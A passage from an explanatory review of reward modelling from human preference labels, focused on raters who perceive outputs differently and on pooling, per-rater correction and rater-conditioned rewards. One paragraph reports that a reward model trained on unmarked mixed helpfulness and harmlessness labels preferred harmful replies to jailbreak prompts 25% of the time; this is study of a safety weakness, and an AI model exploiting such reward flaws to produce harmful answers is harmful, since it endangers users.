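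A routine step in preparing the data can reverse the outcome. Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote. Training on those votes ranks outputs by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts the chart first.

### What the labels leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled labels rank outputs by their mean values if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every output. Perceptual differences rarely meet this condition. Colour-blindness, for example, affects judgements of the tomato images but not of emails.

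Better analysis of the same pooled comparisons can't fix this in general, because each comparison shows which answer a rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose every rater values one answer at 0, while half value a second answer at 3 and half at −1, giving it a mean value of 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the mean would be −1, but the raters would still split evenly and the labels would be identical. A developer might want to give more weight to people with a lot at stake, such as a blind user who can't follow the instructions at all, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

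They also tested the effect of hidden context on real reward models. They trained a model on a mixture of labels that favoured helpful answers and labels that favoured harmless ones, without marking which was which. They then tested it on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. This is only an analogue of raters who perceive outputs differently, because the hidden context was the labelling instruction and an AI model had relabelled half of the data.

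The same experiment suggests a way to keep pooling labels while detecting when it overlooks some raters. The reward model can learn a range of scores for each output instead of a single score, still without information about who the raters are. In one version of this method, the share of variation explained by the outputs themselves fell from 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate datasets to 0.53 for the mixture, a sign that some information was missing. In another version, choosing responses by the low end of their score range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13%. For the phone-plan answers, this cautious rule would tend to select the table, since the chart is worthless to some people. If those people are a very small minority, though, the model might never learn their low scores.

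### Good answers that come second

A forced choice can also hide that a rater would have been happy with either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge answers to 107 questions on local topics. Each question had three answers and three judges, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

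For example, on a question about a village proverb, all three judges accepted practical advice about the local culture, and two also accepted a reading of the proverb as a gentle invitation. A system that keeps only the answer with the most votes would discard the second answer, even though it was not a mistake.

The 79% figure is weak evidence. The judges accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The written reasons are better evidence, because they gave coherent grounds for accepting the runners-up. Chua and colleagues also found no sign that people who accepted more answers were choosing less popular ones. They did not train a reward model, which would give a close second a slightly lower score instead of deleting it. The answer would disappear later, when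 training pushed the language model towards the highest score.

Their raters differed in culture but not, as far as the study reports, in perception. Still, their format would suit a mixed group of sighted and blind raters. Sighted raters might accept both "click the green button" and an answer that also names the keys to press, but narrowly prefer the first. If blind raters accept only the second, the developer learns that the second answer works for everyone, which a forced choice would not have shown.

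Two other papers make the broader objection to pooling. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the loss of rare but important preferences among the expected failures of pooling that works like a Borda count. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the losses accumulate for someone who is in the minority in several ways. For example, a blind user may want different formatting, instructions and length from most users, and a pooled model can get all three wrong.

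### Choosing the raters and the rule

A defender of pooling can accept most of this and reply that a single model serving everybody has to compromise. Even if the reward model conditions on the rater, a developer who ships one model with one default answer still has to choose that answer. Pooling at least gives every label the same weight, and it doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability.

There is also evidence that training on everyone's ratings works better than combining or filtering them first. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to train seven models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242. Averaging the ratings for each response lowered it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and using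 only responses on which all raters agreed by 0.039.

Part of that difference may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so the last method had little left to train on. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves just one rating per response and did almost as well as keeping them all. The finding may not carry over to raters who perceive outputs differently, since these raters differed in demographics, the prompts were about gender, and another AI model scored the results.

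The developer can also change who is in the pool. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between keeping all the ratings and taking a majority vote. The developer can change the voting rule too. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training objectives that correspond to different rules, so the developer can choose one deliberately instead of getting Borda count by default.

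Chua and colleagues object that a more diverse pool does not help if the developer still averages out the disagreement. How much it helps depends on how strongly the majority disagrees. In the earlier Excel example, the answer naming the keys lost because blind raters, who strongly preferred it, were only 1% of the pool. It would tie if they supplied 10% of the labels and win if they supplied more. Sighted users would lose little, because they only slightly preferred the other answer. A developer could recruit extra blind raters just for questions about using software, where their experience matters most.

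The same approach works badly for the two images. If each group prefers its own image nine times in ten, colour-blind raters would have to supply more than half the labels before B scored higher, and the model would then produce the wrong image for most users. If the colour-blind raters are only guessing, recruiting more of them does harm. If they made up half the pool, they would cut the score gap from 2.20 to 0.85 without improving the images for either group.

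## The case for correcting each rater toward one shared score

Two doctors who question the same patient often write down different answers. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without knowing which answers were true. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority answer, and counts how often each doctor disagrees with it. It then uses those counts to give more weight to the accurate doctors, which improves the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

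Supporters of correcting assume that an output has one quality and that each rater is an imperfect instrument for measuring it, like a thermometer that reads two degrees high but is still useful to anyone who knows about the error. *RE-PO* (2025) applies this approach to language models. It estimates the probability that each label is correct and trains the model on the labels in proportion to those probabilities, so a label with a 90% chance of being correct counts nine-tenths for the output the rater preferred and one-tenth for the other. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average probability across their labels.

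### Separating bias from inconsistency

Video researchers have compared this approach directly with rejecting raters. Li and colleagues assume that each score a viewer gives is a sum:

score = true quality of the clip + viewer's bias + viewer's inconsistency × random noise

The bias is how generous or harsh the viewer usually is. The inconsistency, v, is how much the viewer's scores vary after the bias is removed. All three quantities are unknown at the start, so the method estimates them together.

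1. Take each clip's average score as a first estimate of its quality, and each viewer's average distance from those estimates as the viewer's bias.
2. Subtract both from every score. The spread of what is left is the viewer's inconsistency.
3. Estimate each clip's quality again, as an average of the scores minus the biases, in which each score has a weight of 1/v².
4. Estimate the biases again and return to step 2, until the quality estimates stop changing.

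A viewer whose scores vary by one point gets a quarter of the weight of one whose scores vary by half a point. Someone who scores at random gets a large v and almost no influence, so there is no need to reject anyone or choose a cut-off. The biases must sum to zero, because there is no way to tell from the scores whether every viewer is too generous by the same amount or none is.

Li and colleagues compared this model with the BT.500 rejection rule on 22 public datasets. Their model fitted the scores better on all 22, using a measure that penalises each extra parameter. It also gave narrower confidence intervals on all 22, but the default calculation gives every clip in a complete dataset the same interval. When they let the width vary by clip, as BT.500 does, the model's intervals were still narrower on 21 datasets. The exception was the dataset in which four viewers' scores had been shuffled.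 The model correctly estimated a very high inconsistency for all four, but their scores still widened its intervals to an average of 0.57 points, compared with 0.54 for BT.500.

A score with a narrow interval can still be wrong, and nobody knows a video's true quality, so Li and colleagues tested whether each method gave consistent scores. In a crowdsourced Netflix test of 1,859 clips, with about 290 votes per clip, they recalculated the scores from a random tenth of the votes. The corrected scores changed less than those from BT.500. Corrected scores also agreed more closely between laboratories that had tested the same clips. In an ordinary laboratory test, though, the two methods gave nearly identical results, so correction matters most when raters are varied and work in uncontrolled conditions, as raters of AI outputs often do.

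These studies did not look separately at colour-blind viewers. The model should work well for some perceptual differences. If a rater with dyslexia finds every answer tiring and scores them all half a point low, the developer can add the half point back without losing information.

### What remains in a preference label

When a rater compares two answers, a constant bias disappears without any correction. Both answers lose the same half point, so the gap between them stays the same. Raters can still differ in how reliably they notice the gap. The usual way to describe this is to add one number per rater, a sensitivity βᵢ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

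Pᵢ(a preferred to b) = σ(βᵢ × (r(a) − r(b)))

This β is a rater's sensitivity, not the strength of training that β stood for earlier. A rater with a sensitivity of 1 follows the ordinary model, and one with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random. For values in between, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which halving the sensitivity lowers a rater's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. During fitting, each label's effect on the scores is multiplied by the rater's sensitivity, so unreliable raters have less influence. The developer also has to fix the scale, for example by setting the highest sensitivity to 1, because doubling every sensitivity and halving every score would predict the same choices.

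An older method, CrowdBT, gives each rater a probability of reporting the choice that the scores predict. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes it as an extension of Bradley-Terry for crowd workers, whose reliability varies too much for the plain model. CrowdBT suits raters who sometimes press the wrong button, because a rater with a probability of 0.9 still gets one obvious pair in ten wrong. If the model gives each rater a sensitivity instead, errors become rarer as the gap between scores grows, which suits raters who miss only fine differences.

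A rater with low sensitivity can still be useful. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that questioning a less reliable rater is often more informative. This can happen because a very sensitive rater picks the better answer almost every time, whether it is four points better or eight, so the label carries little information about the size of the gap. Under the formula, when the gap is four points, a label from a rater with a sensitivity of 0.5 carries about one and a half times as much information about its size as a label from a rater with a sensitivity of 1. When the gap is one point, the less sensitive rater's label carries less than a third as much. A developer can use this to choose raters only after learning each one's sensitivity.

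Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let the sensitivity go below zero. If a rater consistently prefers the worse output, their method reverses the rater's labels and learns from them. With three reliable simulated raters and one who reversed every preference, it recovered the right scores in all 200 runs and gave the reversed rater a trust value of about −0.84. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it failed in all 200 runs because it treated the three reversed raters as reliable. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". Even with a reliable majority, the method needs starting scores that are equal or fairly close together. With one reversed rater and large random starting scores, it succeeded in only 36% of runs.

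Reversal could seriously distort the labels of disabled raters. Suppose a blind woman labels only answers about using software, and nearly always rejects the ones that sighted raters choose. The method could learn a negative sensitivity for her and count each rejection of "click the green button" as a vote for it. If she also labels many other answers and agrees with the majority about those, her sensitivity would stay positive, and the method would give all her labels less weight instead of reversing them.

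### How far to believe a few labels

A sensitivity or a bias estimated from three labels is mostly luck. Statisticians deal with this by partial pooling, or shrinkage, which mixes the rater's own estimate with the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

w = t / (t + s/n)

and the average gets the rest. Here t is the variance between raters, s is the variance within one rater's labels, and n is the number of labels. With t = 1 and s = 9, a rater with 3 labels gets a weight of 0.25 and one with 27 labels gets 0.75. If a rater's scores have so far run 20 points below everyone else's, the method assumes a bias of 5 points after 3 labels and 15 points after 27.

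Raj tested this on PRISM, using the 0–100 scores of 1,394 people who had each rated at least six chatbot replies. Raj first trained one reward model on pooled preferences. PEBS then fitted a straight line for each rater to predict their scores from the reward model's output, and shrank each line toward the average one. The line's offset is the rater's general scoring level, and its slope is how strongly their scores respond to a change in reward. Raj measured the error on scores not used to fit the lines.

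| Calibration | Reduction in error, compared with one line for everybody |
|---|---|
| Own line for each rater, without shrinkage | 7.02% |
| Shrunken offsets only | 7.46% |
| Shrunken slopes only | 0.74% |
| Shrunken offsets and slopes (PEBS) | 8.58% |

The typical error fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, so most of it remained. The gain was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when predicting scores in a conversation left out of the fitting. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the gain was 9.66%.

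Most of this gain comes from offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. The method also can't change which answer a rater is predicted to prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps the order of the outputs. PEBS and the single line both predicted 68.34% of pairs correctly. The predicted probabilities improved by 5.7% on the measure used to train reward models, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the improvement to a few raters with unusual offsets on hard pairs, which is hard to reconcile with offsets cancelling. There is some evidence that the correction helps in later training. When Raj trained a language model against both versions of the reward, the uncorrected version collapsed once the model had moved far from its starting point, but the corrected one did not.

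Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the differences between raters. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. So a developer could not have replaced each rater's line with one per demographic group. The six characteristics did not include perceptual differences, so this result provides little evidence about them. Colour vision, for example, is very unlikely to have mattered for text conversations.

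Shrinkage works less well for people with few labels. PEBS beat the single line once it had five ratings from a person, but did worse at around three. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter. Slow readers are at particular risk because they produce fewer labels in the same time. Someone who reads at a third of a fast reader's speed produces nine labels while the fast reader produces 27. With the same t and s as before, the slow reader's own estimate gets a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.75, so the method pulls it further toward the average, however unusual that reader really is.

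### Noise that belongs to the output

Some outputs are hard for everyone to judge, so an earlier version of the video model, by Li and Bampis, assigned an ambiguity to each video scene as well as an inconsistency to each viewer. The scene with the highest ambiguity in one dataset showed a toddler by a fountain and was already known to be hard to rate.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, do something similar for language models, using a reward model that predicts both a score for each answer and a variance around it. Preference labels alone cannot determine both, because doubling every score and every standard deviation predicts the same choices. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels to each answer, for whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. Trained on one dataset in which raters often disagreed,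 a plain reward model got 71.7% of pairs right on the benchmark RewardBench. Adding the variance raised this to 73.2%, and adding the thresholds raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But the threshold labels came from other AI models, so part of the gain may come from those models' judgement of quality rather than from a better account of disagreement.

A developer can tell from a high variance that people disagree about the tomato image, but not which people can't see the tomato. An ambiguity term can give those people more influence. In Li and Bampis's model, the weight of a score is 1 / (v² + a²), where a is the scene's ambiguity. When a is 0, a viewer with a v of 1 counts a quarter as much as a viewer with a v of 0.5. If disagreement about colour raises a to 1, the first viewer counts five-eighths as much as the second.

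### Why one number per rater is not enough

The main weakness of correction is that a colour-blind rater is unreliable only where colour matters. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to giving each annotator a single sensitivity, because an annotator may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

Suppose the better output in every pair is worth one point more, and colour determines which output is better in one pair in ten. A colour-blind rater picks the better output 73% of the time when colour doesn't matter and guesses when it does. The single sensitivity that best fits all his labels is 0.89, which is too low for the pairs where colour doesn't matter and much too high for the pairs where it does.

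It also does little to repair the tomato scores, where the true gap is 1. Giving the 8% of raters who can't see the red tomato a sensitivity of 0.89 raises the pooled gap only from 0.908 to 0.925, which recovers less than a fifth of the shortfall. More labels would not help, because the model has the wrong form.

The video experiments hint at the same problem. Li and Bampis's method did much better than rejection when they shuffled all the scores of some viewers, but it had no advantage when they replaced individual scores at random across the dataset, because the model has no term for that kind of error. Colour-blind viewers' errors are even harder to correct because they fall on the same pictures. If several colour-blind viewers miss the same fault, they all score the picture too high, and averaging their scores does not remove the error.

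### A term for the rater and the item together

The remedy is to let the sensitivity depend on the kind of pair as well as on the rater:

Pᵢ(a preferred to b) = σ(βᵢₖ × (r(a) − r(b)))

where k might be "colour decides" or "colour does not matter". The colour-blind rater then has a sensitivity of 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second. His guesses about tomatoes have no effect, the gap returns to 1, and his labels on emails keep their full weight. For colour pairs, this amounts to discarding his labels without discarding him.

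Researchers have begun to build such models. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticises the assumption that a rater's sensitivity is the same in every context. Liu and colleagues let sensitivity vary by type of context and choose the conversation and the rater together. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) also studied raters with different specialities, but Hosseini and colleagues note that its methods were given each simulated rater's expertise in advance. Developers working with real raters have to find out each rater's expertise themselves.

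This correction requires data that many preference datasets lack. The developer needs a stable identifier for each rater and a record of which pairs depend on colour. The developer could find those pairs by running the images through a colour-blindness simulation and seeing which differences vanish. Each rater must also label enough of them. With a gap of one point, it takes about 35 such pairs to distinguish guessing from ordinary performance four times in five, or some 350 labels in total if colour decides one pair in ten. With a gap of three points, nine pairs are enough, so giving each rater a short set of obvious colour comparisons would take far fewer labels than waiting for such pairs to turn up.

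Different raters should also judge some of the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues proved that scores and sensitivities can be recovered, apart from their scale and direction, if chains of comparisons link all the outputs and chains of shared pairs link all the raters. Their training runs gave each rater separate pairs and relied on the common reward model to connect the raters, but they say the proof does not cover this setup. For colour pairs, some of the shared labels must come from people who can see the difference, since labels from a rater with a sensitivity of 0 contribute nothing to the score.

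Correcting raters is much harder if the developer does not know which ones are colour-blind and hopes to discover the groups from the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a finite set of pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. The developer can avoid this problem by recording each rater's colour-vision test result. This also improves the shrinkage, because the developer can pull a new colour-blind rater's estimate for colour pairs toward the average for colour-blind raters instead of the average for everybody.

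Effort needs a different term because it changes which answer the rater prefers, not only how reliably they choose it. Suppose a rater with dyslexia takes half a point off an answer for every hundred words, so the bias does not cancel when two answers differ in length. If other raters value a 400-word answer one point more than a 100-word answer, this rater values it half a point less and chooses it 38% of the time instead of 73%. A developer can estimate a separate length penalty for each rater from pairs of different lengths and add the 1.5 points back. As with the video biases, this measures a rater's dislike of length only relative to other raters' dislike of it.

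Adding the points back makes sense only if the longer answer is better for the person reading it. The same kind of term could capture a blind rater's objection to instructions that identify a button by its colour. With enough labels, the model would predict her choices very well, and the correction would remove her objection from the shared score.

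## The case for a reward model that depends on the rater

A developer can keep the blind rater's objection to "click the green button" by recording who made it. The reward model can then score that answer low for people who can't see the button and high for people who can. Neither score needs correcting, because the answer is useful to one group and not to the other.

### Disagreement as information

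Language researchers call the general idea perspectivism. Xu and Jurgens trace it to a 2015 paper in which Aroyo and Welty questioned whether crowdsourced labels have a single truth behind them. Cabitza and colleagues formalised it in 2023 and called for models that, in Xu and Jurgens's summary, "integrate diverse human viewpoints rather than collapsing them into gold standards". A gold standard is the one label, usually the majority's, that a dataset keeps for each item. Perspectivists object that people who know less can outnumber experts, and that some items have several valid readings, so a majority label can hide a valid one.

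Xu and Jurgens sort more than 110 works by what each method predicts and how it shares data among raters. A method can predict one consensus label, each rater's label, each group's label, or the whole spread of labels. It can fit one function to all raters, a separate one to each, or something in between, the partial pooling described under correction. Researchers have moved from predicting the consensus towards predicting the labels of individuals and groups, or the spread of labels, and the most successful methods use partial pooling. Correction predicts a consensus label, while conditioning predicts an individual's or a group's label.

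In their survey, Xu and Jurgens also find that few models represent the design of the rating page, which they count among the causes of disagreement. A blind rater and a sighted rater may disagree about a table with bad markup but agree about the same table with good markup, so a model given only the rater's identity will get one of the two cases wrong.

### Adding the rater to the formula

The reward depends on the user's request as well as the output, so its full form is r(x, y), where x is the request and y the output. Conditioning adds a description of the person, z:

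P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))

The sensitivities used in correction were also specific to each rater, but they only changed how much each label counted. Here z can change which output scores higher. z can be the rater's identity, a group, a stated need, or a hidden variable that the model infers from a few choices.

The simplest version gives each rater a separate last layer, or head, on top of a shared network. The network turns a request and an output into a list of numbers f(x, y), and rater i's head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

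rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · f(x, y)

Suppose the first number measures how fully an answer covers the phone prices and the second measures how much it relies on a chart. An answer with a chart gets (2, 1) and a plain paragraph gets (1, 0). A sighted rater with weights of 1 and 1 scores them 3 and 1, so picks the chart answer 88% of the time. A blind rater with weights of 1 and −2 scores them 0 and 1, so picks the chart answer 27% of the time. Both raters' labels help train the shared network that produces the two numbers, so the blind rater's head doesn't have to learn separately how to recognize prices.

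Real networks produce thousands of such numbers, and 50 labels from one rater aren't enough to determine thousands of weights. Xu and Jurgens explain that researchers therefore often replace the heads with a short list of numbers for each rater. This list, called an embedding, goes into the shared network along with the item. The method works for thousands of raters with few labels each.

### Inferring the rater from a few choices

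Neither method provides a z for someone who has never labelled anything. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) deals with this by training a second network, the encoder, to read a handful of a person's choices and estimate z from them. The estimate is a probability distribution, q(z), because a few choices leave room for doubt. For each person, training maximises

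the average of log σ(r(x, winner, z) − r(x, loser, z)) over values of z drawn from q(z), minus a penalty for q(z) straying from a standard bell curve.

The first part rewards a z that explains the person's choices. The penalty stops the encoder from memorising each person separately, so similar people end up with similar values of z. The method can also choose which pairs to show a new user, so that it needs fewer answers. The experiments covered three simulated robotics environments and two language tasks in which users had conflicting preferences. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a way to make z affect the score more when a user's choices give a clearer signal.

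This training doesn't tie z to eyesight. If raters differ more in their taste for long answers than in how they perceive charts, z will mostly reflect that taste. A developer who wants z to capture screen reader use has to include pairs where using a screen reader affects which answer raters prefer.

### A mixture that never learns who is rating

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, take another route. Their reward model for robots contains four scoring networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert counts:

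r(y) = g₁(y) r₁(y) + g₂(y) r₂(y) + g₃(y) r₃(y) + g₄(y) r₄(y)

Here y is a recording of the robot's movements, and the weights g are positive and sum to 1. An extra term in the training objective keeps the router from sending everything to one expert.

The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts reward model on labels from 100 crowd workers and used it to train simulated robots to walk and run. The robots scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 when the reward model had a single expert. The gap was negligible with labels from 10 workers and grew as the researchers added more workers, even though the number of labels stayed the same. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels at random, the mixture kept 88% of its original performance and the single expert kept 74%. On tasks that people judge in much the same way, such as opening a door, the mixture did worse than the single expert.

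Yuan and colleagues attribute the gains to experts that specialise in different raters' criteria. But the router's only input is the recording, so the model still pools raters, though with a more flexible function, and gives them all the same score for the same output. It might learn that colour matters for tomatoes and not for emails, but it can't give a red tomato different scores for two people. To do that, the weights would also have to depend on z, as in Xu and Jurgens's DEM-MoE, which builds demographic groups into the mixture.

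### Training for the worst-served group

The methods so far estimate what different people want, but a developer may still have to ship one model for all of them. Max-min training chooses the model whose lowest group average is as high as possible:

maximise, over models, the minimum over groups z of the average r(x, y, z)

In the earlier example, the chart was worth 10 to people who look and 0 to people who listen, while the table was worth 1 and 2. The chart's lowest value is 0 and the table's is 1, so the table is the max-min choice, whether listeners are 40% of users or 1%. A model that can vary its answers does slightly better by giving the chart one time in eleven, which brings both groups to an average of 1.82. Max-min is a way to divide the loss from not knowing z between the groups. A model that has access to z can avoid that loss by giving the chart to those who look and the table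 to those who listen, for values of 10 and 2.

Max-min also needs the level of each group's scores, which preference labels don't contain. Adding five points to all the listeners' scores wouldn't change the predicted choices, but it would raise the chart's lowest score to 5 while the table's stayed at 1, so max-min would switch to the chart. The variational paper raises a related problem, that learned rewards can have very different scales for different users. A developer can measure each group's gain from a common starting point, such as the untrained model's usual answer, but has to justify that starting point on grounds other than the labels. A small group's average score is also noisy, and under max-min it can decide the result for everybody.

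### What z should be for a user

Someone who asks a chatbot about phone plans has usually never labelled anything for its developer. How hard it is to find this person's z depends on what z stands for.

| What z is | What the developer must record in training | Where a new user's z comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's identity | Who gave each label | Nowhere, so the developer has to borrow a rater's value or average over several |
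| Group, such as colour-blind people | Each rater's group | The user discloses it |
| Stated need, such as "read aloud" | The conditions under which each rater judged | The user chooses a setting |
| Hidden variable | Several labels from each rater | The model infers it from the user's choices |

Inference sounds the least intrusive, but it can be slow. Suppose again that one user in a hundred is blind, and that blind users choose the answer naming the keys to press 95% of the time, while others choose it 45% of the time. Someone who chooses that answer six times out of six has a 47% chance of being blind, and someone who chooses it ten times out of ten has a 95% chance. If the chart and the table have the values given above, the chart is the better choice until the probability that the user is listening reaches 82%, which would take nine such answers in a row. Pairs that divide the two groups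 more sharply would speed this up, but the model could instead ask a single question, such as "Should answers work when read aloud?"

If the user gives no information, the developer can choose whose reactions to predict. Xu and Jurgens describe jury learning, which predicts individual raters' votes and lets the developer choose the jurors. A developer could require blind jurors for questions about using software, regardless of what share of the original raters were blind.

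The language model also needs z as an input. If the developer trains it on a reward that depends on z but doesn't give it z, it can only learn one compromise for everybody.

### The precedent in hearing research

Researchers who develop hearing aids have been conditioning predictions on perception for years. An audiogram records the faintest tone a person can hear at each of several pitches. Many programs take a recording of speech and a listener's audiogram, and predict what percentage of the words that person will recognise. *Non-Intrusive Intelligibility Prediction for Hearing Aids* (Zezario, 2025) compares 17 predictors that need no clean copy of the speech. Thirteen of them use hearing-loss information. Some of these feed the audiogram into the network alongside the sound, while others first run the sound through a simulation of the person's hearing loss.

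*HASA-net* (2021) introduced a network that predicts sound quality and intelligibility from speech and a listener's pattern of hearing loss. Hansen (2023), in *Multi-objective Non-intrusive Hearing-aid Speech Assessment Model*, describes a larger version for people with normal or impaired hearing. The original network learned to reproduce the scores of two existing formulas, HASQI and HASPI, which already take hearing loss into account. Its accuracy therefore can't show how much the pattern of hearing loss helps predict real people's responses.

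Even the best-known studies often don't compare their models with and without the audiogram. The model in *Speech foundation models on intelligibility prediction for hearing-impaired listeners* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) won the second Clarity Prediction Challenge with a typical error of 25.1 percentage points, compared with 28.7 for the official baseline. But the baseline, built on HASPI, also uses the audiogram, so this difference doesn't show how much the audiogram helps, and the paper leaves its role in the winning model to future work. *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures* (2020) does report a significant benefit from the audiogram, even in a simple model that only raises the threshold of hearing.

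*Analysis of Spatial, Binaural, and Better-Ear Benefits* (Röttges, Hauth and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measure of the gain. The researchers studied 738 people, with and without hearing loss, who repeated sentences heard in noise. They had the threshold at which each person recognised half the words, with the noise coming from the front or from one side. Everyone heard the same kinds of sound, so a predictor without information about the listener would give everyone the same threshold and explain none of the differences between them. The researchers predicted thresholds first from the audiogram alone, then from the audiogram and the person's result with the noise in front.

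| What they predicted | Differences explained by the audiogram | With one earlier result added |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with noise from the side, both ears | 57% | 74% |
| Threshold with noise from the side, better ear only | 55% | 68% |
| Benefit of moving the noise to the side | 26% | 26% |
| Benefit of adding the second ear | 18% | 18% |

The last two rows are the closest to preference labels because they compare two conditions for the same person. Anything that makes someone better or worse at every listening task cancels out, so the earlier result adds nothing. A rater's general harshness cancels out in the same way when they compare two answers. The audiogram still explains some of the remaining differences between people, but a much smaller share than it does for the thresholds. Röttges and colleagues attribute this partly to how little these benefits vary from person to person.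 A developer should therefore expect a smaller gain from conditioning preferences on the rater than the first two rows suggest.

In another comparison, a formula that ignores hearing loss tracked word recognition better than one that accounts for it. Sutherland, Close and colleagues (2024), in *Using Speech Foundational Models in Loss Functions for Hearing Aid Speech Enhancement*, used 2,779 recordings from the second Clarity challenge. The share of words that hearing-impaired people recognised had a correlation of 0.71 with STOI, which uses no information about the listener, and 0.47 with HASPI, which takes their hearing loss into account. Sutherland and colleagues suggest that HASPI may be a poor measure, or that the severity of hearing loss made little difference in these data.

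The audiograms may have made little difference because hearing-aid software had already adjusted each recording for its listener. *No Audiogram* (Zhou, Mo and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between the loudness of the recordings and the listeners' audiograms. Similarly, if a developer gives every table proper markup, blind and sighted raters may disagree less, and there may be less need for the reward model to distinguish between them.

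Zhou and colleagues then replaced the audiogram with a sample of each listener's past scores, which is close to inferring z from a few choices. With 64 past scores, the typical error averaged 23.9 points across three test sets, compared with 26.2 for the challenge winner's method, which uses the audiogram. Most of the improvement came from the first four scores. However, each test set had only five listeners, and the researchers had adjusted the scores for loudness using each listener's average hearing loss, so the method still used some audiogram information.

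Choosing the right raters can also make z unnecessary. Sabin, Taddei and Bailey (2026), in *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding*, asked people with hearing loss to rate how easy speech was to understand in recordings of 83 hearing-aid products. Their model receives the sound and a clean copy of the speech, but no information about the listener. In loud scenes, its predictions for new devices had a correlation of 0.89 with the average ratings, as high as the reliability of the ratings allows.

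Pooling succeeded here, but within a fairly uniform group. Sabin and colleagues programmed every device for the same standard pattern of hearing loss and predicted averages, each usually based on dozens of ratings, so most differences between listeners had already cancelled out. They also left out people with profound hearing loss, about 2% of sessions, because their ratings were "systematically atypical". A model without z would probably work worst for those people.

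### Groups and the people in them

If z is a rater's identity, adding the rater's group gives no new information in principle, because the identity already determines the group. Groups are useful for people who have given few labels or none, which includes most users. They help only if patterns learned from some members of a group predict the labels of other members.

For social groups, the evidence is mixed and mostly discouraging. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues for the finding that modelling demographic groups may bring limited gains. They also cite a 2025 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues, which found that language models trained with demographic details appear to rely more on signals from individual annotators than on patterns shared by the group. This can happen because a few details together often identify one person. If a dataset has only one 60-year-old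 Norwegian woman with a doctorate, those details identify her, and what the model learns from them may not apply to another woman with the same details. Raj also found that six characteristics explained very little of the variation between raters.

Perceptual groups may do better because perception affects the label more directly. Deuteranopia stops a person from distinguishing certain colours, whereas age only makes some opinions a little more likely. Röttges and colleagues used the audiogram to explain more than half of the differences in thresholds, with a version of their model that they had not fitted to the people they studied. However, recognising words is similar to preferring an output, not the same.

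People with the same diagnosis still differ. Zhou, Mawalim and Unoki (2025), in *Modeling Multi-Level Hearing Loss for Speech Intelligibility Prediction*, point out that people with similar audiograms can understand speech in noise quite differently. Their simulation of hearing loss also blurs fine detail in pitch and timing, with more blurring for more severe loss. Its error in predicting intelligibility was 16.5% lower than HASPI's for people with mild loss and 6.1% lower for people with moderate to severe loss, though the first figure comes from only 67 test recordings. Similarly, one blind user may listen to an answer while another reads it in braille, and a single z for "blind" would give both the same answer.

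Xu and Jurgens warn that a model built to represent a minority can stereotype it when the group's data are sparse. If one rater in a hundred is blind, a set of 10,000 labels would include about 100 from blind raters, perhaps ten of them about software. Ten are enough to notice a preference as strong as the one for naming the keys. But if blind raters choose an answer 55% of the time and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time, it takes about 190 labels to detect the difference four times in five. The model would therefore learn the group's most obvious needs, but its predictions about the rest would be unreliable.

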